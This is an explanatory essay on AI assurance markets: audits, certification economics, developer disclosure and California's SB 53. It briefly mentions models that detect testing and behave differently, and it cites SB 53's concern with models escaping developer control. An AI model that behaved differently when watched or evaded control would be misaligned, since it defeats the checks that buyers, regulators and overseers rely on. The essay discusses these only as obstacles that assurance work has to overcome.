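# The market for independent AI assurance: audits, certification and disclosure

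## What AI assurance is and who takes part

AI assurance means measuring and checking an AI system, or the company that develops it, and reporting the result so that other people can judge how far to trust it. Testing laboratories, accountancy firms, specialist start-ups and research groups do this work, as do AI developers when they examine their own products. The practice takes its name and much of its method from accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's books and tells investors whether they can rely on them. Cyber security and quality management adapted this arrangement before anyone applied it to AI.

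The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was the UK government's advisory body on data and AI. Its *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) divides assurance into an information problem and a communication problem. The information problem is finding out whether a system deserves trust, and the communication problem is telling the people who depend on the system what was found, in terms they can use. A developer that tests its model thoroughly but doesn't share the results has solved only the information problem.

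CDEI also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People may trust an untrustworthy system and be harmed, or avoid a trustworthy one and miss its benefits. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for a US Commerce Department agency, uses the phrase "justified confidence" for what assurance should produce. By that measure, an audit can succeed by giving buyers good reason to reject a system.

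### One example, from claim to decision

In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants to buy an AI triage tool that reads the notes and vital signs of patients arriving at the emergency department and ranks the patients by urgency. The vendor says the tool catches 95 per cent of the patients who need a doctor within ten minutes.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and argument to weigh how likely it is to be true. A vendor's claim that "our tool is safe and fair" would not qualify until the vendor said what it meant by "safe" and "fair".

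The next step is to set the criteria an assessor will use to judge the tool. A tool that flags every patient catches every urgent case, so the hospital needs to set a maximum rate of false alarms as well as a minimum detection rate for urgent cases. It also has to decide whether to treat as correct the triage nurse's judgement on the day or that of a panel of doctors reading the file afterwards.

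Then the assessor gathers evidence. Suppose she runs the tool on the records of 10,000 past visits, 500 of them urgent, and it catches 475, or 95 per cent, so the claim holds. But 60 of those 500 patients were over eighty, and the tool caught only 45 of them, or 75 per cent. The lower figure matters more to a hospital in a retirement town, though with so few patients behind it, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. CDEI borrowed this part of its scheme from accountants, who want evidence to be both sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). Ten thousand records from a children's hospital would be sufficient but not appropriate, because they wouldn't show how well the tool works for elderly patients.

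The assessor reports a conclusion, which should name the version of the tool she tested and the patients she tested it on. The confidence it carries, which auditors call the level of assurance, depends on what she examined and what she had to take on trust. The hospital's managers then rely on the report to decide what to do. They might sign the contract, refuse it, or buy the tool and have a nurse re-check every patient over eighty.

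### Evaluation, audit, certificate, accreditation, disclosure

Running the tool on old records is an evaluation, a measurement of what a system does. An audit uses that measurement as one piece of evidence and also examines what a test score can't show, such as whether the vendor trained the tool on the same records, whether the version tested is the version on sale, and who in the company decides that a fault is bad enough to warn customers. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion.

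Terminology varies between documents. Goodman reserves "audit" for independent examinations and treats audits as a type of "evaluation". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "assessment" as the broad term and divide it into verification, which determines whether a particular claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it. They want both because a company that claims only to have thought about safety before release will pass verification easily, but an auditor who also holds it to an outside standard can still find it inadequate.

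*Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates itself. For the hospital, a certificate would replace a long report with a short answer, which is only as informative as the standard behind it. In early 2023 CDEI interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of the system to mature, because principles, standards and assessment techniques have to develop first.

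Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certification body is competent and impartial. In the short edition of the UK roadmap, CDEI calls this "checking the checkers".

All of this draws on disclosure, the release of information about a system or its developer. The vendor might publish its test results, file them with a regulator or show them to an auditor in confidence. None of these is assurance by itself. The agency for which Goodman wrote, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published an overview of the same project, *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024). It describes disclosure as an input whose effect depends on liability law, regulation and whether customers can use what they learn.

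### Who knows what

CDEI listed the people and bodies involved in AI assurance and what each needs before trusting an AI system. The table below adapts that list to the hospital.

| Party | In the hospital case | What they know | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that built the triage tool | Training data, test results, known faults | Which standards apply, and where liability will fall |
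| Buyer | The hospital's managers | Their budget, their patients, the vendor's sales material | Whether the tool works on their patients |
| Deployer | The emergency department that runs it | How staff use the tool on a busy night | What results to expect, and when to overrule them |
| Assessor | A testing or audit firm | Whatever the vendor and the hospital let it see | Which standard to apply, and whether the evidence is reliable |
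| Standards body | A committee that writes test methods for such tools | What experts agree on | Whether its methods are technically right for the product |
| Accreditor | The national body that vets assessors | The assessor's staff and procedures | Whether the assessor is competent and impartial |
| Regulator | The medical-device agency | The law, and the incidents that people report | Whether the tool complies |
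| Affected public | Patients | Very little, perhaps not even that software ranked them | Enough about the tool's part in their care to exercise their rights |

The buyer and deployer here are the same organisation but usually different people, and they need different things from an assessor. Managers decide once whether to buy the tool, while the nurses using it have a decision to make every few minutes. CDEI also gives frontline users the job of explaining the system's compliance to the people it affects. Patients bear the consequences of a bad tool, but CDEI lists the role of affected individuals in demonstrating trustworthiness as "N/A".

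The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the manufacturer or supplier examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, a user or purchaser examines it, and in a third-party assessment, an independent body does.

In the hospital case, the vendor's engineers can see everything but have strong reasons to be lenient. The hospital's own analysts, if it employs any, have good reason to be rigorous because their colleagues will have to live with the tool, but the vendor may show them little beyond a demonstration. Many of those who need to check AI systems have this difficulty. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) observed that regulators, executives and frontline users often lack either the information or the specialist knowledge to do so. An independent firm can supply the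 knowledge and has no tool to sell, but it starts with less information than anyone and depends on the vendor for more. Brundage and colleagues describe the same problem at the companies that build the most capable models, where insiders have the access but outsiders have the credibility.

CDEI concluded that the business interests of companies in the AI supply chain will often make first- and second-party assurance insufficient. That seems right for a triage tool but would be too strong as a rule for every purchase, since the hospital doesn't need an outside auditor for software that sorts its car-park permits.

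Sources also differ on who counts as a third party. Goodman writes that companies can audit themselves or submit to an audit by "a contracted second party" or a third party. By that wording, a consultancy under contract to the vendor seems to be a second party. ANSI uses "second party" for purchasers, so the same consultancy could call itself a third party if it counts as independent. A buyer who reads "independently assessed" on a brochure should therefore ask who hired the assessor.

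### Where the idea came from

By 2019 more than eighty organisations had adopted principles of AI ethics. The principles were not binding, and outsiders could rarely tell whether a developer followed its own. In April of that year a group of researchers held a workshop on what might replace such promises, which led to the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Its 59 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Intel. The report notes that people who board aeroplanes rely on the norms, laws and institutions that support aircraft safety, rather than on the manufacturer's publicity. It makes ten recommendations for building something similar for AI, covering institutions, software and hardware.

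Brundage and colleagues asked only for a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits of AI systems, for which nobody had yet established techniques. They left open who would pay and whether the auditors should be public bodies, private experts or some mixture. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards organisations would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

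*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a short paper in *Science*, condenses the argument and defines the auditor's role more precisely. Developers cannot publish everything, such as private user data. An auditor can examine the restricted material and then either vouch for the developer's claims or release the information in anonymous or aggregated form. According to the paper, this works only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has consequences.

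The UK roadmap appeared in the same month, December 2021. While the researchers had asked how an honest developer could prove its honesty, CDEI asked how a country could build an industry to provide that proof. It cited British cyber security, which had 43,000 full-time workers in 2019, as a precedent. Its officials worried that much of the existing demand came from companies concerned about their reputations, which could commission only the checks most likely to flatter them. CDEI hoped for a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years, by December 2026. *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), still described the market as nascent and the quality of its services as unclear.

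In the United States, NTIA asked the public 34 questions about AI accountability in April 2023 and received more than 1,440 comments. Goodman's report followed in March 2024. It describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system supports independent evaluation, and evaluation supports consequences through liability, regulation or the market. The most contentious of its eight recommendations was that federal agencies should require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed.

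Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to NTIA's call for independent audits on the day it was published. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that American businesses should spend their money on AI developers and engineers instead of "more auditors and lawyers", and that voluntary frameworks adapt faster as the technology changes. Audits do cost money, as the researchers acknowledged in 2020. Her case for voluntary frameworks is weaker because, although they can include outside audits, the vendor with the worst triage tool has the least reason to sign up.

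### What a working market needs

These proposals differ, but they all need roughly the same things, namely a precise claim or a standard to check and enough access to test it. Some qualities are harder to test than others. An assessor can measure how many urgent patients a tool catches, but CDEI notes that no one can formally guarantee that a system's outputs are fair. For qualities like fairness, assessors rely on structured judgement, such as the Canadian government's questionnaire for its own automated decision systems, which had 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation when CDEI described it.

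Checking the triage tool requires expertise in emergency medicine, statistics and machine learning. Few people have all three, so the work probably calls for a team. The hospital also needs a way to tell whether a team is competent or only appears to be.

An audit is useful only if someone acts on the result. If the managers would have signed the contract whatever the assessor found, the audit was a waste of money. Outside pressure to act on assurance results seems to be growing. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the British trade body techUK, investors now require assurance evidence as part of due diligence, insurers consider assurance practices when they decide on cover, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

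## Why buyers cannot tell safe AI from unsafe, and what a certificate changes

The vendor of a triage tool knows more about its faults than the hospital does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it can drive good products out of a market even when buyers would gladly pay for them. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explained how this happens with used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave him a share of that year's economics prize, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to its field.

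### The market for lemons

To apply the argument to AI with invented numbers, suppose half the systems on sale are safe and half are unsafe. A safe system is worth 100 to a buyer and an unsafe one 40. A safe system costs the vendor 80 to supply, because testing and safeguards are expensive, while an unsafe one costs 30. Each vendor knows whether its system is safe, but buyers know only the proportions.

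If buyers could tell safe systems from unsafe ones, they would buy both. Because they can't, they offer every vendor the average value, 70. That is less than a safe system costs to supply, so vendors of safe systems withdraw. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain, and the price falls to 40. With full information, 100 sales would have produced a combined gain of 1,500 (20 on each safe system and 10 on each unsafe one), but the 50 remaining sales produce only 500.

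The loss in this example comes from the safe systems that go unsold. Buyers are not cheated, since they pay 40 for something worth 40. Akerlof similarly argued that the cost of dishonesty in business includes the honest trade it drives out as well as the money it takes from customers.

Whether the market collapses depends on the numbers. If two-thirds of the systems were safe, the average value would be 80 and the safe vendors could just afford to stay. In Akerlof's own example, the market collapses completely. The quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At any price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at 0.75*p*. Since this is always less than the price, no cars are sold.

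Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and professional licensing. He also warned that these institutions tend to be large, and that concentrations of power can develop, with "ill consequences of their own".

### What a pass is worth

Now add a certifier whose test passes 95 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 500 of each kind, 475 safe and 100 unsafe ones pass. A certified system is therefore safe with probability 475/575, or 82.6 per cent. This is an application of Bayes' formula:

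P(safe | pass) = *sa* / [*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*]

Here *s* is the share of systems that are safe, and *a* and *b* are the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems. A certified system is worth 40 plus 82.6 per cent of the 60-point difference, or about 89.6, which is 9.6 more than a safe system costs to supply. One safe system in twenty fails the test, so the vendor of a safe system can afford a fee of about 9 if it pays before it knows the result.

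The certificate's value falls quickly as more unsafe systems get through:

| Unsafe systems that pass | Chance that a certified system is safe | Worth to a buyer | Safe vendor's margin before the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 97.0 | 17.0 |
| 20% | 82.6% | 89.6 | 9.6 |
| 35% | 73.1% | 83.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 65.5% | 79.3 | −0.7 |
| 95% | 50.0% | 70.0 | −10.0 |

The safe vendors leave again once the test passes more than 47.5 per cent of unsafe systems, even if the certificate is free. The share of safe systems matters as much as the test. If only one system in ten were safe, buyers would pay about 61 for a system that passed the original 95/20 test, and no safe vendor could sell at that price. With these costs, the 95/20 test brings safe vendors back only when between about 30 and 67 per cent of systems are safe. Above that range, they would have stayed without it.

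These figures assume that buyers know both pass rates and pay what a system is worth on average, but real buyers often dislike risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value an AI investment at its expected return minus a penalty, λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty. A certified system in the example has a standard deviation of 22.7, so a buyer with a λ of 0.5 would pay only 78.2 for it, and the safe vendors would leave the market.

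The figures also assume that every vendor applies. At a fee of 9, even an unsafe vendor would apply, because a one-in-five chance of raising its price from 40 to 89.6 is worth 9.9. But suppose the certifier charged 15 and buyers came to expect that only safe vendors applied. A certified system would then sell for 100. Applying would be worth 12 to an unsafe vendor, less than the fee, and 19 to a safe one. As long as buyers cannot tell a failed system from one that never applied, the higher fee keeps unsafe vendors away, and a certificate based on a mediocre test becomes as reliable a sign of safety as one based on an excellent test. This works only if unsafe vendors know they are unsafe.

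### Why safe vendors don't simply publish their results

If a safe vendor can prove that its system is safe, it shouldn't need a certifier. Suppose four triage tools catch 95, 85, 75 and 65 per cent of urgent cases, and buyers assume that a silent vendor's tool is average, at 80 per cent. The best vendor publishes its figure. The other three now average 75, so the vendor at 85 publishes too, and the one at 75 follows because the last two average 70. Only the worst vendor is left, and buyers correctly take its silence as a sign of a poor tool. Economists call this process unravelling.

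Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published his version as *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981).

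The proof assumes that disclosure costs nothing. In the example above, a safe vendor earns 20 on a system that it can prove to be safe, so it will stay silent if proving this costs more than 20. AI developers may well face such costs. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a Digital Trust Council paper (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), argues that a firm which documents its system's limits, for instance in a model card, shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak. A risk that the firm wrote down and did not fix can hurt it more in court than one it never acknowledged, while a competitor that says little avoids this exposure. If that is right, a careful vendor may stay silent on its lawyer's advice, and buyers would be wrong to read its silence as proof of a bad product.

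Milgrom also assumed that buyers can check what the salesman tells them, including his claim to have told them everything. A hospital can check neither. It doesn't know whether the vendor measured detection among patients over eighty and hid the result, or never measured it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes a case in which the seller's test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with good results announces them. One with bad results keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell it apart from a seller whose test was inconclusive. This seems the most serious of the gaps for AI, because there are so many tests that a developer could plausibly not have run.

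Buyers also have limited attention. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only *k* of the available facts, and the salesman reports the *k* most favourable. This buyer at least understands the selection and assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. A buyer reading a vendor's benchmark scores would have to make the same assumption.

In a disclosure experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out. A hospital buying its first triage tool gets almost no such feedback, unlike a supermarket shopper, who gets plenty.

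A certifier can check the vendor's data without publishing them and give the buyer one result to consider instead of many. Certification can also restart unravelling, the process in which sellers disclose because buyers treat silence as a bad sign. Stahl and Strausz (2017) compare certificates that sellers commission with inspections that buyers commission. A buyer learns nothing about the product by choosing not to inspect it, but if the seller could have bought a certificate and didn't, she can infer that the seller probably has something to hide.

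### How much a monopoly certifier would reveal

The discussion so far assumes that the certifier reports its results faithfully and has no influence over them. But a business that sells certificates also chooses how much to reveal. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. The certifier can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

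In an extreme case, the AI systems already exist, so vendors will accept any price, and a certifier sells a seal to anyone who pays 30. Buyers assume that a system without the seal is unsafe and offer 40 for it. They offer 70, the average value of a system, for one with the seal. Vendors of safe and unsafe systems are then all willing to pay the 30, so buyers learn nothing from the seal. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) sets out a formal version of this case and describes such a certificate as purely a way of extracting money.

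If a safe system again costs 80 to supply, an empty seal no longer works, because the safe vendors would leave and the certifier would lose their fees. It has to reveal enough to keep them. Suppose it has a perfect test. It could run a strict scheme, charging each applicant 20 and passing only safe systems. The 50 safe vendors in every 100 would apply, and it would collect 1,000. Or it could run a lax scheme, charging 10 and deliberately passing one in five unsafe systems. A certified system would then be worth 90 and all 100 vendors would be willing to apply. The certifier would again collect 1,000, so it has no financial reason to prefer the strict scheme.

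Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove the general result that a certifier can earn the same maximum profit from a flat fee as from one that varies with the grade it awards. To earn that profit from a flat fee, it has to blur the grades so that strong and weak sellers will all pay the same price, whereas a varying fee lets it reveal every seller's quality. This complicates the case for flat fees, which regulators have favoured because a certifier that earns more from better grades is tempted to award them too freely.

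Blurred grades are common outside AI. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers which award a pass or a fail, such as Underwriters Laboratory, typically keep exact test results confidential. It contrasts America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) presents Energy Star as a model for certifying AI. A simple label can help a hurried shopper, but a hospital needs the actual test result for patients over eighty.

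Celik and Strausz reach a different conclusion from Lizzeri's by separating what sellers already know from what only a test would reveal. Their monopoly certifier offers certificates at several prices, and each seller's choice reveals how confident it is in its product. The certifier reveals everything the sellers know but holds back on new testing. Sellers with strong products are more likely to pass a rigorous test, so including one in the cheap package would attract them to it. The certifier would then have to cut its prices to keep them buying the expensive package. In one of their worked examples, the most profitable menu includes no testing. They conclude that regulators should focus on increasing testing. That advice suits AI, because developers often don't know how their systems will behave in use.

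Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to fully reveal what they know about quality. In the example, a rival could offer a strict seal for 10. A safe vendor would keep 10 with the strict seal and nothing with the lax one, so all the safe vendors would switch and the lax seal would soon be worthless. They would switch only if buyers could tell which seal is strict. A hospital that can't judge a triage tool may be no better at judging the firms that test such tools, and it would then face a market for lemons in certificates.

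### How writers on AI use the argument

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to AI ethics in *AI Certification*. They argue that certification can reduce information asymmetries and give developers a reason to behave well, though they say it is no panacea. They also expect it to be useful to rival developers, who would each like some assurance that the others are building to a high standard.

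Drawing on management research, Cihon and colleagues warn that certification commonly fails in two ways. A firm may display the symbol without doing what it stands for, which in the worked example means a high pass rate for unsafe systems. Or firms may comply fully with a scheme that doesn't achieve its goal. Buyers would then learn nothing from the certificate about the 60-point difference they care about, even if it were perfectly administered.

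Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply Akerlof's model more directly. They argue that a firm that pays for safety teams, ethics boards and adversarial testing cannot charge more for its product, because buyers hear the same claims from every firm and discount them all. They compared ten instruments for governing AI, from the EU's AI Act to company toolkits, and rated how well each one sends a signal that buyers can use. Six got "none", three "partial" and one, a Swiss consumer label, "strong". They assigned these ratings themselves, and they go on to propose a certificate that would fill the gap. Their claim that the market penalises candid firms is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and a review of practice in the field. They don't measure lost sales or lawsuits, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

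In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent felt their firms had expertise in the subject. Just eight people, or 14 per cent, rated their own ability to assess AI risk as good. Oliver Nixon, who led the research, adds in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that 74 per cent felt confident about environmental, social and governance questions generally. The difficulty therefore seems particular to AI.

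The sample is weak, however. The investor network Reframe Venture ran the survey between September 2025 and February 2026 with two partner organisations, and all three promote responsible AI to investors (Fehlinger, 2026, *Pioneering VC Survey*). Reframe Venture recruited through an open call in its newsletter, where it said it had 50 replies and hoped for 100. Those who replied are probably keener on responsible AI than most investors, so the 73 per cent is likely to be too high. The same bias makes the 14 per cent more persuasive, because enthusiasts are probably better prepared than other investors.

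Nixon himself writes that large companies' purchasing demands are turning responsible AI into a sales requirement, and that firms building trustworthy AI are the ones succeeding commercially. If so, some buyers can already tell which AI is trustworthy, which would weaken the lemons diagnosis. Neither he nor Papakonstantinou and colleagues offer sales data that would settle the question.

### Whether AI really is a market for lemons

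A company can often try an AI product for weeks, far longer than a used-car buyer's test drive. Trials reveal everyday faults, such as a slow interface or frequent wrong answers, but they are much worse at finding rare ones. At the rates in the hospital example, a trial of 500 visits would include about 25 urgent patients, three of them over eighty. A tool that misses a quarter of urgent patients over eighty would still have a 42 per cent chance of catching all three, which would falsely reassure the managers.

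Large customers can run their own tests on more data, and some employ people who know how. But Tomei and colleagues describe large enterprises as unsure how to measure the risks of AI, and see this uncertainty as a major barrier to adoption. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that testing also gets harder when a model can detect that it is being tested and behave accordingly. And if 200 hospitals each spend £50,000 checking the same tool, they spend £10 million on largely the same work, which would be a good reason to pay for one shared assessment even if every hospital could do its own.

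Two of Akerlof's other remedies, guarantees and brand names, are also used in AI. Tomei and colleagues report that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. A vendor that knows its product is bad should be reluctant to offer such a guarantee, but the guarantee is worth less from a start-up that could not pay a large claim. Brand names help because disappointed customers can stop buying, but only if the customers notice that something went wrong.

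The model's assumption that sellers know the quality of their product fits AI least well. A developer may not know how its tool will perform in a hospital it has never visited. Akerlof noted that when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain, trade can go ahead at a price that reflects average quality. In the example, vendors that didn't know whether their system was safe would sell at 70, since their average cost is 55. The market would appear to work normally, but half the systems in use would be unsafe. Making vendors disclose what they know would not help in that case, because someone would first have to test the systems.

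AI also differs from used cars in its costs. The owner of a good car can decline to sell and keep the car, but a developer has already spent the money on safety by the time its system is ready. *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* models markets in which producers choose how much to spend on quality, and the information available to buyers determines whether that spending pays off. In the running example, safety costs an extra 50. The 95/20 test gives a safe system a 75-point better chance of passing, and a pass raises the price by at most 60, so safety adds at most 45 to expected revenue. A developer interested only in profit would therefore skimp on safety. Safety would be profitable only if a certifier that passes 95 per cent of safe systems passed fewer than 12 per cent of unsafe ones. A certificate may therefore be accurate enough to keep careful vendors in business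 without giving other vendors enough reason to invest in safety.

Safety seems to fit the lemons model better than AI products as a whole do. Buyers can see whether a system is fast, fluent and useful, and they pay for that, but they can't easily see how often it fails badly. A vendor that spends money on reducing those failures therefore has trouble earning it back.

Some buyers may not care much whether a system is safe. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that many purchasing decisions turn on price, convenience, speed or brand, and that a certificate will change little unless procurement rules, insurers or regulators take account of it. A buyer who valued a safe system at 60 instead of 100 would not pay enough to cover its cost of 80, even if it had a flawless certificate. The example also counts only what safety is worth to the buyer. When a triage tool overlooks an urgent case,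 most of the harm falls on a patient who had no part in the purchase, and a certificate can make the hospital pay for that patient's safety only as far as the hospital already cares about it.

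## What developers disclose and what disclosure can prove

An assessor can check a triage tool only if its vendor has made a testable claim and kept records. She can run the tool on new patients herself, but without a record of which patients' data the vendor used for training, she can't tell whether the vendor's own test used the same patients. A hospital choosing between two tools also needs both vendors to report the same measure. It can't compare one vendor's detection rate for patients who need a doctor within ten minutes with another's for patients who need one within the hour.

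Some people want to make disclosure a condition of certification. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, which answered NTIA's request for comments, recommended that governments write this condition into regulation and cited Singapore's AI Verify as a model. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) quotes the recommendation in a footnote but does not adopt it. NTIA's own position is that whoever puts an AI system on the market should have to prove that it works as claimed, and keep proving it while the system is in use. NTIA thought a voluntary certificate could help if it was rigorous and independent, but that requiring certification for every AI system would be impractical. It also reported a concern that licensing before release would protect large companies from new competitors.

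The working group's condition would place little burden on an honest applicant if "disclosure" meant showing the evidence to the certifier, who has to see it anyway, but a far greater one if it meant publishing everything.

### The documents

The datasheet is the oldest of the standard documents. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2018, borrowing the idea from the sheets that come with electronic components. It describes why and how someone collected a dataset, what the dataset contains, what is missing, and which uses suit it. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, which describes a trained model's intended uses, limitations and test results, with the results preferably broken down by groups of people. A model card with that breakdown for the triage tool would have given a separate figure for patients over eighty.

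A system card covers a whole product, meaning the model and the filters, instructions and tools around it. Developers of the most capable models use them to report tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, and describe their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that these cards often cite outside testers, some of whom worked with non-public information.

A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, how the company will look for them, and who decides. Because the framework is a promise, outsiders can later compare it with what the company did. In a risk report, the company argues from evidence to a conclusion about how much danger its models currently pose. That conclusion can be wrong even if every fact in the report is right. An incident report, probably the document developers least want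 to write, describes a single failure, including when it happened and, ideally, why.

### Three kinds of reader

Developers can give any of these documents to the public, to a regulator, or to an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Anyone can test a published claim, but attackers and competitors can read it too, so developers leave things out. A regulator that receives reports from several companies may notice a fault they share, though the public must trust that somebody at the agency read the reports carefully. An auditor can see the most, including test logs and internal records, but everyone else gets only the auditor's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would likewise vary access to audit reports, giving the full text to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to outsiders.

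### How much companies reveal

A group of researchers at Stanford and other universities produces the best measurements of public disclosure by scoring the developers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products). *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the scores to bring data to a muddled debate and push companies to publish more. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) describe the third and most recent edition in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

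The researchers score each company out of 100, with one point for each listed item of information it makes public. In the 2025 edition, 34 items concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern its use after release. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Each company could then reply to its draft score. The replies, many of which clarified or added information, raised scores by almost ten points on average.

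| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | The companies (7) and the researchers (6) |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) asked 19 companies to write their own reports, and 14 did. Those companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, so a good part of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58 came from asking companies for the information.

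The drop to 41 is harder to interpret because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, companies once earned a point for a vague description of a model's abilities, but now have to list the ones they specifically trained it for. The 2025 edition also added four companies, all with low scores, and without them the average would be about 49. Fewer companies agreed to write a report, which probably lowered scores too. The share fell from 74 to 30 per cent, according to the project's web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

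Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was one of the three highest scorers that year. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Changes to the questions seem unlikely to explain all of that, since IBM's and Writer's scores rose.

Companies say least about their training data. On average, they earned 15 per cent of the points for the data's basic properties, such as size and languages, and 31 per cent for how they obtained it. They averaged 26 per cent on computing power and 25 per cent on usage, but 69 per cent on acceptable-use policies, which they have to write for customers anyway. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Many publish a model card or technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that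 these generally omit essential facts about the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on a group of items covering basics such as the model's size and architecture.

Twelve of the 13 companies published scores for their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can inflate a model's scores. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results on release. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards worked.

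Wan and colleagues partly attribute companies' silence to copyright lawsuits over training data, competition over computing power, and the fear that customers will cite published risks in lawsuits. They also think much of the silence is a choice, because companies under similar pressures behave so differently. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score is good evidence that near-complete disclosure is possible for a company like IBM, which sells to businesses and put the cost of one Granite model at about $10 million, but weaker evidence that it is possible for companies that have spent vastly more and regard their training methods as their main advantage.

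Even published information can be hard to find, and few hospitals would search for it as thoroughly as the researchers did. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers searched by hand and also ran an AI agent. For the average company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 items, and missed material that they had found on eight. It also returned a lot of irrelevant material, which took expertise to weed out.

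A more basic limit of the Index is that it gives companies points for disclosing information, whether or not that information is favorable. A company can even earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM's score of 95 shows that the company is open about its model, but readers still have to judge from the disclosures whether the model is safe.

### What California and New York require

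California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made some disclosure compulsory since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

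The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that misled thousands of patients one at a time would fall outside the definition.

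A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

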